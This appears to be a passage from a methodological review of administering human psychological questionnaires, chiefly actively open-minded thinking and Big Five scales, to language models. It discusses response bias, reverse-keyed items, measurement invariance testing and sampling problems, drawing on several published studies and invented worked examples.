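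AOT questionnaires were not among the four, and they are probably less common in training text than the Big Five inventories. This probably offers little protection, because it is easy to tell what an item such as "It is OK to ignore evidence against your established beliefs" measures. However, a model's ability to produce a target score on request doesn't show that it aims for one when nobody has asked it to.

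The last explanation is the training that developers give a model, after it has learned to predict text, to make it behave as a helpful assistant. Okada and colleagues find it unsurprising that models present an idealised personality, because most have been trained to be helpful and avoid giving offence. An assistant that sounds reasonable and considers several points of view will tend to approve of open-mindedness. But the same training could also discourage strong answers, so that a model chooses "agree slightly" over "agree strongly". Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models released since their first study used less of the scale than older ones, and they suggest that training towards moderate answers might be the reason. They didn't test this, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

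### When models give nearly the same answer

If nearly every model agreed that evidence should change minds, the questionnaire could measure something real and still be no use for ranking the models, because their scores would be too similar to tell them apart.

Reliability can also mean the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between respondents. Suppose people's true AOT scores have a standard deviation of 0.60 points per item and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.26 (invented figures). The reliability is 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.26²) = 0.84, the value Stanovich and Toplak report. If models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 and the error stayed the same, the reliability would fall to 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.26²) = 0.13.

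A true correlation of 0.30 with belief revision would then show up as about 0.11, even if the researcher measured belief revision perfectly. Detecting a correlation that small would take more than 600 independent models. Repeating the questionnaire many times would average out error from random draws, but not error from the choice of wording or layout.

The available evidence points to small trait differences between models, though not always because the models agree enthusiastically with the items. Scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale, which makes models as hard to rank as a cluster at the top does. The models tested by Meyer and colleagues scored near the middle on all five personality traits. In the survey study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, models answered as real employees whose details appeared in the prompt. The typical text-writing model chose the two ends of the scale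 for 3% of its answers, compared with 27% for people, and the midpoint for 38%, compared with 21% for people.

Models' scores might vary more if the items were harder to agree with. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that secular respondents would endorse belief revision so readily if the item named their vote against Donald Trump in 2020. Items about specific beliefs would leave more room for models' answers to differ, but they would also measure opinions on those subjects, a problem that general items were meant to avoid.

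### Who is the respondent?

A language model's answers to a questionnaire depend on both the trained model and the prompt, which may describe a character for the model to play. This makes it less clear who or what the respondent is than when a person fills in the questionnaire.

Meyer and colleagues treat each model in its default state as one respondent, because its default behaviour is most relevant to how people use it. Even in this state, the prompt includes an instruction to act as a respondent. The researchers also count different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents, since the developers trained each one separately. Such models still have much in common, so 56 of them provide less information than 56 unrelated respondents would. The researchers call it an open question what should count as an individual model.

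Other studies create their respondents by giving the model personas. Serapio-García and colleagues used short biographies, and Okada and colleagues used their 50 characters. In these studies, the differences between "respondents" come largely from the prompts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed this by removing the employee profiles from their requests. Decision models that involve no randomness then gave the same 68 answers all 100 times.

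A prompt can also tell a model how open-minded to be. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), such instructions changed the model's score on the "Open-Mindedness" scale of the BFI-2. A company that deploys a model usually adds its own hidden instructions, so two products built on the same model might get different scores. Researchers therefore need to use the same prompt when comparing models, but to describe a particular product they have to test it under the instructions it is deployed with.

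### Separating a trait from a response bias

A respondent who tends to agree with any statement will agree with "A person should always consider new information" and also with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". An open-minded respondent will agree with the first and disagree with the second. Meyer and colleagues use this contrast to separate the two influences. They write respondent i's answer to item j as

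x<sub>ij</sub> = m + k<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − m) + b<sub>i</sub> + error.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait, and b is the response bias, which is positive for a habit of agreeing and negative for a habit of disagreeing. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. With enough items the error averages out, which leaves a respondent's mean answer to the forward items (F) and mean raw answer to the reverse items (R), before any reverse-scoring:

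F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

The bias has the same sign in both equations and the trait has opposite signs. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. If trait and bias vary independently of each other, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), and their covariance is Var(b) − Var(θ). The correlation between them is therefore

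ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)).

If the differences between respondents come only from the trait, ρ is −1, because those who agree more with forward items agree less with reverse items. If the differences come only from bias, ρ is +1. Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)) = (1 + ρ)/2.

The researchers applied this to 56 models: 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 10 proprietary ones. Every model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered. About half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

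| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, 56 models | Forward–reverse correlation, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. For openness, the trait closest to AOT, the correlations in the table imply shares of 86.5% and 13.5%.

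Five models each gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out only reduced the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models often mishandle negation, and many reverse-keyed items contain it, but excluding those negated items barely changed the correlations either.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, so a large share for bias can mean that biases vary a lot or that traits vary very little. In an invented example, bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points among both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people and 0.1 among models. Bias would then account for 20% of the variance among people and 90% among models. In the actual data, the models varied little in their traits and widely in their biases.

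Bias was weaker in the proprietary models. The difference was statistically significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028). Their bias matched the median person's in size on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The open-weight models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

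The researchers tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since released newer ones. Ten models are also too few to establish how much of the variation among leading systems is due to bias. The 81–90% figure applies to a group made up mostly of fairly small open-weight models, and the share could well be lower among the systems most people use.

### Why a biased questionnaire can look reliable

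The study's other main result is about consistency. Besides the measures of five personality traits, the models completed 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. The human comparison group for the risk measures had 1,507 people. Across all 29 instruments, the researchers compared the proportion of reverse-keyed items with the average correlation between items after reverse-scoring.

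The correlation between these two quantities was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items for models was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Psychologists would normally take such values as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the models' average correlation fell to about zero, with an alpha of −0.52 on one task, while consistency among people stayed well above zero.

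Response bias produces this pattern. When models differ only in how readily they agree, those that agree more with one item also agree more with every other item. If all the items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates positively and alpha is high. Reverse-scoring half the items turns their high answers into low scores, so pairs with opposite keying correlate negatively and cancel the positive correlations.

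The result held when the researchers showed the models earlier items, used probabilities instead of written answers, or reversed the order of the options. Across ten combinations of these conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. The result also applied to the gambles, where choosing option B whatever it offers is the equivalent of agreeing with everything. A behavioural task therefore needs balancing as much as a questionnaire does. If the correct response in a belief-revision task were always to switch from A to B, a model that prefers B would appear to revise its beliefs well.

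The cause of the bias is still unclear. It doesn't look like simple agreeableness from assistant training, because some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. But Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through this training, so they couldn't compare behaviour before and after it. The bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks, so a researcher can't safely estimate a model's bias on a personality test and subtract it from the model's AOT score.

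They also acknowledge that their equation leaves out other habits, such as preferring the midpoint or the ends of the scale, and that their results cover only personality and risk, not AOT. AOT items may suit models better, because many personality items presuppose a body or a social life ("I like to go to parties"), whereas most AOT items are general claims about good thinking. Models might therefore base their answers more on the content of AOT items, but only data on those items could confirm that.

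### What balanced keying can do for AOT scores

The two most recent questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) balance forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items fairly well. The 13-item version has five forward-keyed and eight reverse-keyed items. Baron's 11-item version, as listed in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, has six forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items.

Neither version has equal numbers of forward-scored and reverse-scored items, so a bias toward agreeing still affects the total slightly. If that bias raised every answer by one point, a model would gain five points and lose eight on the 13-item version, a net loss of three out of a possible 78. On the 11-item version it would gain six and lose five, a net gain of one out of 55. The same bias would therefore make the model look slightly less open-minded on the 13-item version and slightly more open-minded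 on the 11-item version.

The keying also makes alpha more informative. The 13-item version has 38 pairs of items with the same keying and 40 with opposite keying, and the 11-item version has 25 and 30. If models differed only in response bias, the positive correlations between same-keyed items and the negative correlations between opposite-keyed items would roughly cancel, and alpha would be close to zero or below it. A high alpha across models on either form would be hard to explain by a habit of agreeing, though that habit alone could produce the same alpha if all the items were forward-keyed.

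In an invented example of this separation, models A and B both average 4.6 on the forward items of a five-point scale. On the reverse items, before reverse-scoring, A averages 2.0 and B averages 4.0. For A, the trait estimate is 3 + (4.6 − 2.0)/2 = 4.3 and the bias is (4.6 + 2.0)/2 − 3 = 0.3. For B, the same formulas give 3.3 and 1.3. Model C has no disposition to revise its beliefs but always picks the answer that sounds best.

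| Invented model | Forward mean | Raw reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Average score on the 11-item version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.33 |
| B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.42 |
| C | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.60 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would give all three models the same score. The reverse items show that much of B's apparent open-mindedness is a habit of agreeing. They don't reveal the problem with C, which scores as the most open-minded of the three and appears free of bias.

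Balanced keying doesn't catch C because the admirable answers are to agree with forward items and disagree with reverse items, which is also how a respondent with the trait would answer. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about their own equation, which counts social desirability as trait variance. Balanced keying therefore corrects for indiscriminate agreement, but not for the influence of the praised norm, the wish to make a good impression or the knowledge of which answer scores well. Pairing equally desirable statements would help with some of these. Testing what the model does with evidence avoids the problem more directly, because approving of the norm doesn't raise the model's score.

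The bias estimate can be wrong when the forward and reverse items aren't exact opposites. "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" is reverse-keyed in the 13-item version, but someone could agree with it and also believe that evidence should change minds. The formula would count agreement with both as bias. With only five or six items of one kind, one or two such statements can noticeably change the estimate.

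A model that misreads items can also appear to be agreeing with them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that one decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people. Its answers to reverse-keyed items were 6.2 human standard deviations too high, while its answers to forward items were slightly below the human average. A general tendency to agree would have raised both. The researchers conclude that the model answered most negated statements as though they were positive. Averaging the forward and reverse means would hide this difference, so a study of AOT in models should report them separately.

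### A survey audit that scored its own items the wrong way round

Reverse-keyed items protect against bias only if the researcher scores them correctly. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to answer 68 workplace items as real Lithuanian employees would, and compared their answers with those of 263 employees. Thirteen of the items were reverse-keyed.

In the first version of the paper, the human answers to those 13 items had already been reverse-scored, but the models' answers had not. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 before reverse-scoring and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, so they almost agreed. The file gave the human average as 4.14, which made their views look opposite.

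The second mistake was in how the researchers measured acquiescence, the technical term for a habit of agreeing. They subtracted the average answer to reverse items from the average answer to forward items. But a respondent who marks 5 for everything scores zero on this measure, and one who reads each item carefully scores high. Together, the two mistakes made gpt-5.4-mini appear 1.29 human standard deviations more inclined to agree than people were. The figure is 0.21 in the follow-up paper, which corrects both mistakes.

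The scoring error also made the models look less like people than they were. After the correction, the overall similarity score rose for all 36 models that the researchers could rescore, by a median of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking also changed, with gpt-5.4-mini falling from first place to tenth. The correction did not change the audit's main conclusion that models are not a drop-in replacement for human respondents. The best model scored 0.813, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to the answers of other employees (0.824).

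An AOT study would be more vulnerable to this mistake, because eight of the 13 items in Stanovich and Toplak's version are reverse-keyed. A model that averaged 5.5 out of 6 on the forward items and 1.5 on the reverse items should score 5.5 overall. Without reverse-scoring it would score (5 × 5.5 + 8 × 1.5)/13 = 3.04, and a researcher might report it as rather closed-minded. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking one item whose answer is easy to predict, which is enough to show that the items are being scored in the wrong direction.

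## Testing whether a scale measures the same thing in models and people

An AOT score may not mean the same thing in a language model as in a person, even if every item is scored in the right direction. Suppose a model and a person both average 5 out of 6 on the 13-item questionnaire. Their scores are comparable only if the items relate to open-mindedness in the same way in models and people, a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists test for it when they use a questionnaire in a new country or language. Researchers can apply the same statistics to models if they can assemble a suitable sample of them, which is the hardest part.

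### The factor model

The test starts from the usual model of an item answer, here with the technical terms for the baseline, the weight and the noise:

item answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

Researchers usually express the trait in standard deviations from the average. The intercept is then the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait, and the loading is how much it changes for each standard deviation increase in the trait.

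The position paper by Sühr and colleagues uses William Meredith's 1993 definition of invariance, which requires that, among respondents with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on their group. Researchers normally test for this in stages, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must match in the two groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
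| Configural | Which items go with which trait | The structure of the trait |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

A further level, strict invariance, also requires the error to vary equally in both groups.

An AOT questionnaire would fail at the configural level if models' answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items reflected two separate traits. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that human questionnaires often split this way when models answer them. The questionnaire would fail at the metric level if an item that reflects open-mindedness strongly in people reflected it only weakly in models. Scalar failure is easier to miss, because the items can correlate with each other normally even when every comparison of average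 scores between models and people is wrong.

### An item with a shifted intercept

Take the reverse-keyed item "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", with answers from 1 to 6. Suppose a person of average open-mindedness answers 2.5, and the answer falls by 0.8 for each standard deviation of the trait. Suppose also that assistant training makes models reluctant to endorse anything that sounds disparaging, which lowers every model's answer by one point at any level of the trait (all these figures are invented). The two equations, leaving out the error, are

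person: answer = 2.5 − 0.8 × trait

model: answer = 1.5 − 0.8 × trait.

A model with an average trait answers 1.5. A researcher who applies the human equation to that answer will place the model (2.5 − 1.5) / 0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations above the human average, or more open-minded than about 89% of people. The difference comes entirely from the intercept.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons between models if training lowers every model's answer by the same amount, because the models keep their order and the item's correlation with a belief-revision task doesn't change. Testing whether higher-scoring models revise their beliefs better therefore requires the models' intercepts to match one another, but not to match the human intercept. If one developer trains harder against disparaging statements than its competitors do, its models will look more open-minded on this item. The position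 paper similarly argues that because developers fine-tune their models on different data, we can't assume a benchmark works the same way in all of them.

Training could also shift models towards the approved answer on every item. If the shift were proportional to each item's loading, the result would look exactly like a real difference in open-mindedness. An invariance test detects intercepts that are out of line with the rest, so it would miss this bias. A scale must pass the test before averages can be compared, but passing doesn't rule out social desirability bias.

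Real answer scales have ends, so the equation above can predict answers outside them. It predicts that a model one standard deviation above average will answer 0.7, but the lowest available answer is 1. Models would cluster at 1, and the item would stop distinguishing between them. For short scales, researchers often estimate thresholds instead of intercepts. Thresholds are the trait levels at which respondents move from one answer to the next. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* describes equal thresholds as the usual requirement for comparing averages with data from language models.

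### How researchers judge the fit

The standard method is confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items depend on which trait, then checks how closely that specification reproduces the relationships in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the specification fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. By convention, a value of at least 0.95 is acceptable. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the specification's complexity, and should be no more than 0.06.

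To test invariance, researchers fit the same structure to both groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts. A large drop in fit at either step means the groups differ. The threshold for a large drop is set by convention. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) counts either step as failed if CFI falls by at least 0.010 and RMSEA rises by at least 0.015. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows CFI to change by almost 0.02 when the loadings are made equal, but by less than 0.01 when the intercepts are. Since the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another, researchers should choose their limits before they see the data.

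Similar average scores do not show that a scale measures the same thing in models and people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares real respondents with respondents simulated by a language model on a questionnaire with four subscales. Average scores did not differ significantly on any subscale. However, the four-factor structure fitted the two groups poorly even when the loadings were allowed to differ between them (CFI 0.894, RMSEA 0.099), and the variances differed markedly.

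The position paper explains why models can easily match human averages. On a five-point personality questionnaire, human averages lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a respondent who gives the same answer to every item will score 3 after reverse-scoring, which is within that range. Human-looking averages are therefore weak evidence that models have "human-like" personalities.

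### Where the Big Five structure broke down

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test the structure itself in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. They first measured response bias on a 50-item personality questionnaire by reverse-scoring the reverse-keyed items, then subtracting their average from that of the forward-keyed items. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 4. About a million people averaged close to zero, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, well outside the normal human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not statistically unusual.

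The researchers then used the 60-item BFI-2. Like alpha, factor analysis requires respondents who differ, but a model that simply repeated the questionnaire varied too little, even at higher temperatures. To create more variation, the researchers had each model answer as 100 short personas (with statements such as "I love to hike") in two versions of the experiment. One version started a new conversation for each item, and the other kept all the items in one conversation. In another version, they used no persona but fixed the model's answer to the first item and let it complete the other 59 with that answer in view. Each version produced 100 completed questionnaires per model.

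In people, the BFI-2's items form five clear blocks, one for each trait, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction from forward-keyed ones. None of the models reproduced the five blocks in any version, although GPT-4 partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones. The fit figures below are for personas that answered all the items in one conversation.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
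|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

All of these values, including the human ones, are below 0.95, so the argument depends on the gap between models and people. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's values are almost the same as the human ones. Dividing each trait into three facets (sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion) improves the fit for people and worsens it for GPT-4. Adding a factor for response bias made the human fit acceptable or very nearly so, but the same calculation did not converge for the models.

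Sühr and colleagues did not formally compare loadings or intercepts across groups, because there was no point in constraining them to be equal when the structure didn't fit the models. The alphas were still all at least 0.70, the usual minimum, and Llama 2 had the highest alpha but some of the worst fit.

The study's sample of a hundred questionnaires is small for 60 items, and its human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. Liking to hike is also weak evidence of how conscientious someone is, so the personas gave the models few reasons to vary along five separate dimensions. The results are good evidence that this questionnaire didn't work with these models and prompts as it does with people, but they are weaker evidence about models in general and don't concern AOT.

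### The case for abandoning human tests

The position paper goes further and recommends that researchers stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for AI. One example comes from the BFI-2's "Open-Mindedness" scale, which measures openness to experience. In a sample of 470 people, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded at 0.60 on that trait. In 100 runs of GPT-4 without personas, it loaded at 0.25. Squaring these standardised loadings gives the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

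This is less damaging than it looks, because all 100 runs came from the same model. If GPT-4 had a perfectly fixed level of openness, every run would share it. Differences between runs would then come from random draws and earlier answers in the conversation, and an item's loading would be close to zero however well it distinguished GPT-4 from other models. Giving one person the same questionnaire a hundred times would have the same problem. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them identically every time, as a stable respondent would, and factor analysis can't use items whose answers don't vary. The position paper acknowledges that it is debatable whether one model can represent a population.

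The paper's broader argument doesn't depend on this example. Researchers can't prove that a model lacks a trait, but anyone who interprets a model's score as they would a person's has to show that the scale measures the same trait in both. The paper acknowledges that tests may rank models usefully without measuring a human trait. Researchers could also write items specifically for models, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). But those items need validating too, and they may not predict how a model handles evidence.

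### The case that human tests can work

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion using similar personas. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related characteristics. They treated each of 1,250 combinations of biography and instructions as one respondent, and used the same combinations for every questionnaire.

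If both questionnaires measure extraversion, versions of the prompt that produce a high score on one should produce a high score on the other. For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, the correlation between matching scales averaged 0.90. It was 0.59 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 0.82 for the two larger ones. The base Llama 2 models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, had correlations of about zero.

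The scores also related to other tests much as they do in people. For example, openness to experience correlated with measures of creativity at 0.59 to 0.84 in the larger instruction-tuned versions of PaLM and Llama 2. When the researchers described a personality in the prompt at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, the scores followed the requested level closely in 11 of the 12 models they tested.

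These results are hard to dismiss as noise. The same prompts produced nothing coherent in the base models, so the procedure didn't create the agreement automatically. Larger instruction-tuned models can keep a described character consistent across hundreds of separate items, which matters for anyone who wants a model to play a role.

All the variation behind the correlations came from changing the prompt given to one model, GPT-4o, so they don't show that GPT-4o itself has a level of extraversion that both questionnaires detect. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly correlated total scores, while Sühr and colleagues tested whether the individual items had the same structure as in people. Total scores can agree even when that structure is absent, which may partly explain the studies' different results. Sühr and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the 300-item questionnaire may suit models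 better than the BFI-2, and PaLM may have been better at simulating personalities.

### How two questionnaires can agree without a shared trait

Two measures can correlate because researchers collected them in the same way, which psychologists call shared-method variance. Suppose each questionnaire score is the sum of a trait, an effect of the prompt and some noise. If the three are independent and both questionnaires respond equally to the first two,

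correlation = (trait variance + prompt variance) / (trait variance + prompt variance + noise variance).

If the trait variance is zero, the prompt variance is 0.09 and the noise variance is 0.01, the correlation is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. One biography might make a model answer more positively in general than another does, which would change its scores on both questionnaires.

Comparing different traits helps to separate these explanations. If a prompt effect raised every score equally, extraversion would correlate with agreeableness as strongly as with another measure of extraversion. In Serapio-García and colleagues' data for GPT-4o, correlations between matching traits averaged 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than the average between different traits. Scales for different traits therefore had an average correlation of about 0.42. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives 0.56 (0.84 − 0.28).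 In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated.

GPT-4o's scores did distinguish between the traits, but they also overlapped considerably in ways that no single trait explains. Consistent role-play could explain even the part specific to each trait. A model that recognises extraversion items in both questionnaires can use the same hints in a biography to answer both, without needing any disposition outside the role.

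Versions of the AOT questionnaire also share items, so a correlation between two of them would partly be the correlation of those items with themselves. It would be more convincing to compare a questionnaire with a different kind of measure, such as a behavioural task, without reusing the persona prompt that produced the variation in questionnaire scores.

### Finding enough independent respondents

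Researchers have three ways of getting a sample of model answers, and none of them resembles recruiting a few hundred strangers.

Repeating the questionnaire with one model is the cheapest. But repeated runs reveal only how repeatable the model is, as *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) notes in explaining why they can't stand in for a stability check on people. Treating the runs as independent also makes results look far more certain than they are. A formula from survey research, the design effect, shows by how much:

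design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1).

Here n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is how similar the answers within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked most of their 20 models to respond 30 times to each of 225 scenarios about cultural values. At a temperature of zero, the repeats were almost identical, so the design effect was close to 30. Counting all 6,750 responses as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

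Researchers can get as many varied answers as they want by giving a model different personas, but the variation comes from the characters. If the model has learned that people who distrust intuition also tend to welcome contrary evidence, its characters' answers will reflect that. A persona sample could therefore reproduce the human structure of AOT perfectly and show only that the model has learned how human attitudes correlate.

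Using different models comes closest to the original question, but models are few and related. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many built on a handful of pretrained models, according to the position paper. Suppose a study tests 56 models from 14 families of four, and the similarity within a family is 0.6 (invented figures). The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so the sample is equivalent to 20 independent models. According to Didenko and colleagues, the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test can rise to 8–12% with panels of 11 to 20 models.

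The full test is difficult with a small sample of language models. A one-factor model of the 13-item AOT questionnaire has 39 parameters to estimate in each group (13 loadings, 13 intercepts and 13 error variances), so a sample of thirty language models would have fewer respondents than parameters.

### What differences between models have in common

The most relevant study of a sample of different models includes a measure of need for closure, a desire for definite answers that overlaps with AOT. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They presented each item separately, without specifying who was meant to be answering. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, then looked for dimensions along which all the scores varied together.

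One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next for 12.0%. Need for closure correlated with the main dimension at 0.913 in absolute value (the sign is arbitrary in this analysis). Scores on a questionnaire designed to detect overly favourable self-presentation correlated with it at 0.910. If the two questionnaires had nothing else in common, the shared dimension would make them correlate at 0.913 × 0.910 = 0.83. A researcher who saw only that correlation might conclude that models' need for closure was closely tied to their tendency to present themselves favourably, when both scores might mostly reflect a more general habit.

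To find out what the dimension was, the researchers asked three psychology interns to rate 300 of the items. Models at one end of the dimension agreed more with items about inner experience, and those at the other end with socially desirable items. The ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the dimension.

The figure for need for closure also calls for caution, because the researchers weighted the questionnaire's items to capture a main pattern of difference between models instead of using its normal scoring. This weighting makes a strong correlation with a general dimension more likely. The pattern covered 28.3% of the variance in the items, and the rest could contain information about closure. The researchers derived the weights from the 32 models that had answered every item.

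AOT might give different results, because few of its items mention the respondent's own feelings and habits, while most need-for-closure items do. A model's willingness to describe itself as having experiences should therefore affect AOT scores less, but social desirability could affect them just as much or more. Any study of AOT in models should include a measure of desirable responding and check whether the AOT items still correlate with each other after controlling for it.

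### Digital twins and the sample-size problem

Researchers can get a large sample by giving a model information about real people and asking it to answer as each of them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared such "twins" with the people they were based on. Their invariance test treats a questionnaire as a network of items linked by their correlations. An item's loading is the total strength of its links with other items in its group.

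With a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the twins often reproduced the five groups of items, at least after the researchers removed some items. But none of the comparisons with people showed metric invariance, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings, most often those for neuroticism and openness to experience. In a second dataset, with 702 people and a 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half the items differed. More detailed information about each person improved the twins' predictions but didn't make their loadings match people's.

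The twins' answers also varied much less than people's. Zhang and Ma argue that this makes scalar invariance hard to achieve for reasons that have little to do with meaning, and they chose the network method partly for that reason. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the standard factor model allows one group to vary less than another in the trait itself. If the twins instead use a narrower part of the answer scale at every level of the trait, the loadings shrink and the intercepts move, which is a real difference in measurement.

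Twins do provide enough respondents, but like personas, they test how well a model predicts people's answers. An open-minded person's twin should agree with AOT items whether or not the underlying model handles evidence well.

### Is invariance a fair demand?

Human questionnaires often fail these tests too. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* reports that its questionnaire didn't achieve full scalar invariance across countries. It used partial invariance instead, which lets the intercepts of some items differ and compares estimated trait levels rather than raw averages. Didenko and colleagues describe a longer-running dispute over whether cross-cultural surveys need strict invariance. Christian Welzel and others argue that it is too restrictive for comparing societies, while Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Boris Sokolov found that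 Welzel's own index of "emancipative values" lacks invariance across countries and that only its items on personal choice in matters such as abortion are comparable.

Rejecting an AOT score for models would be inconsistent if the fault were one that psychologists tolerate between countries, but the faults may differ. When a questionnaire fails between countries, often only some items have shifted, and partial invariance can handle this by letting those items' intercepts differ. In the studies of models, the models have agreed with opposite statements and their answers haven't shown the expected groups of items, which letting intercepts differ can't fix.

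The level of invariance required should depend on the claim. The claim that models are more open-minded than people compares averages, so it requires at least partial scalar invariance. The claim that open-mindedness is as strongly associated with belief revision in models as in people requires comparable loadings. The claim that models with higher scores revise their beliefs better can be true without any invariance between models and people, but it requires a direct test against behaviour. Meuleman's objection is strongest against the first claim, and Welzel's position is easiest to defend for the last.

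### Running the test on an AOT questionnaire

A study of the 13-item questionnaire could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the respondents.** Test as many separately developed models as possible in their default state, and record which ones are related. Average each model's answers over several wordings and layouts, then count the model once.

2. **Check the human data.** Give people exactly the same items and answer scale. Stanovich and Toplak's single-factor result predates the final wording, so a poor fit in models would mean little until that wording has passed in people.

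3. **Look at each item before fitting anything.** Report items on which models hardly differ, since these can't contribute to a factor analysis. Check that models which agree more with forward-keyed items agree less with reverse-keyed ones, the pattern that Meyer and colleagues found in people but not in models.

4. **Fit the structure separately in each group.** Use one factor for AOT and another for response bias. If the structure fails in the models, stop there and report the failure.

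5. **Compare the loadings, then the intercepts or thresholds.** Set the limits for acceptable changes in fit beforehand. If only a few items differ, let them differ and say which they are.

6. **Test for a more general habit.** Add questionnaires on desirable responding and need for closure, and see whether the AOT items still form a factor of their own.

With only a few dozen models, steps 4 and 5 may be inconclusive. One simpler check is to compare the loadings in people and models using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. The coefficient can be misleadingly high. If four items load 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in people and 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in models, the order is reversed, yet the coefficient is about 0.86, above the 0.85 that researchers often accept as fair similarity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė dealt with this by shuffling the items many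 times to see what values arise by chance.

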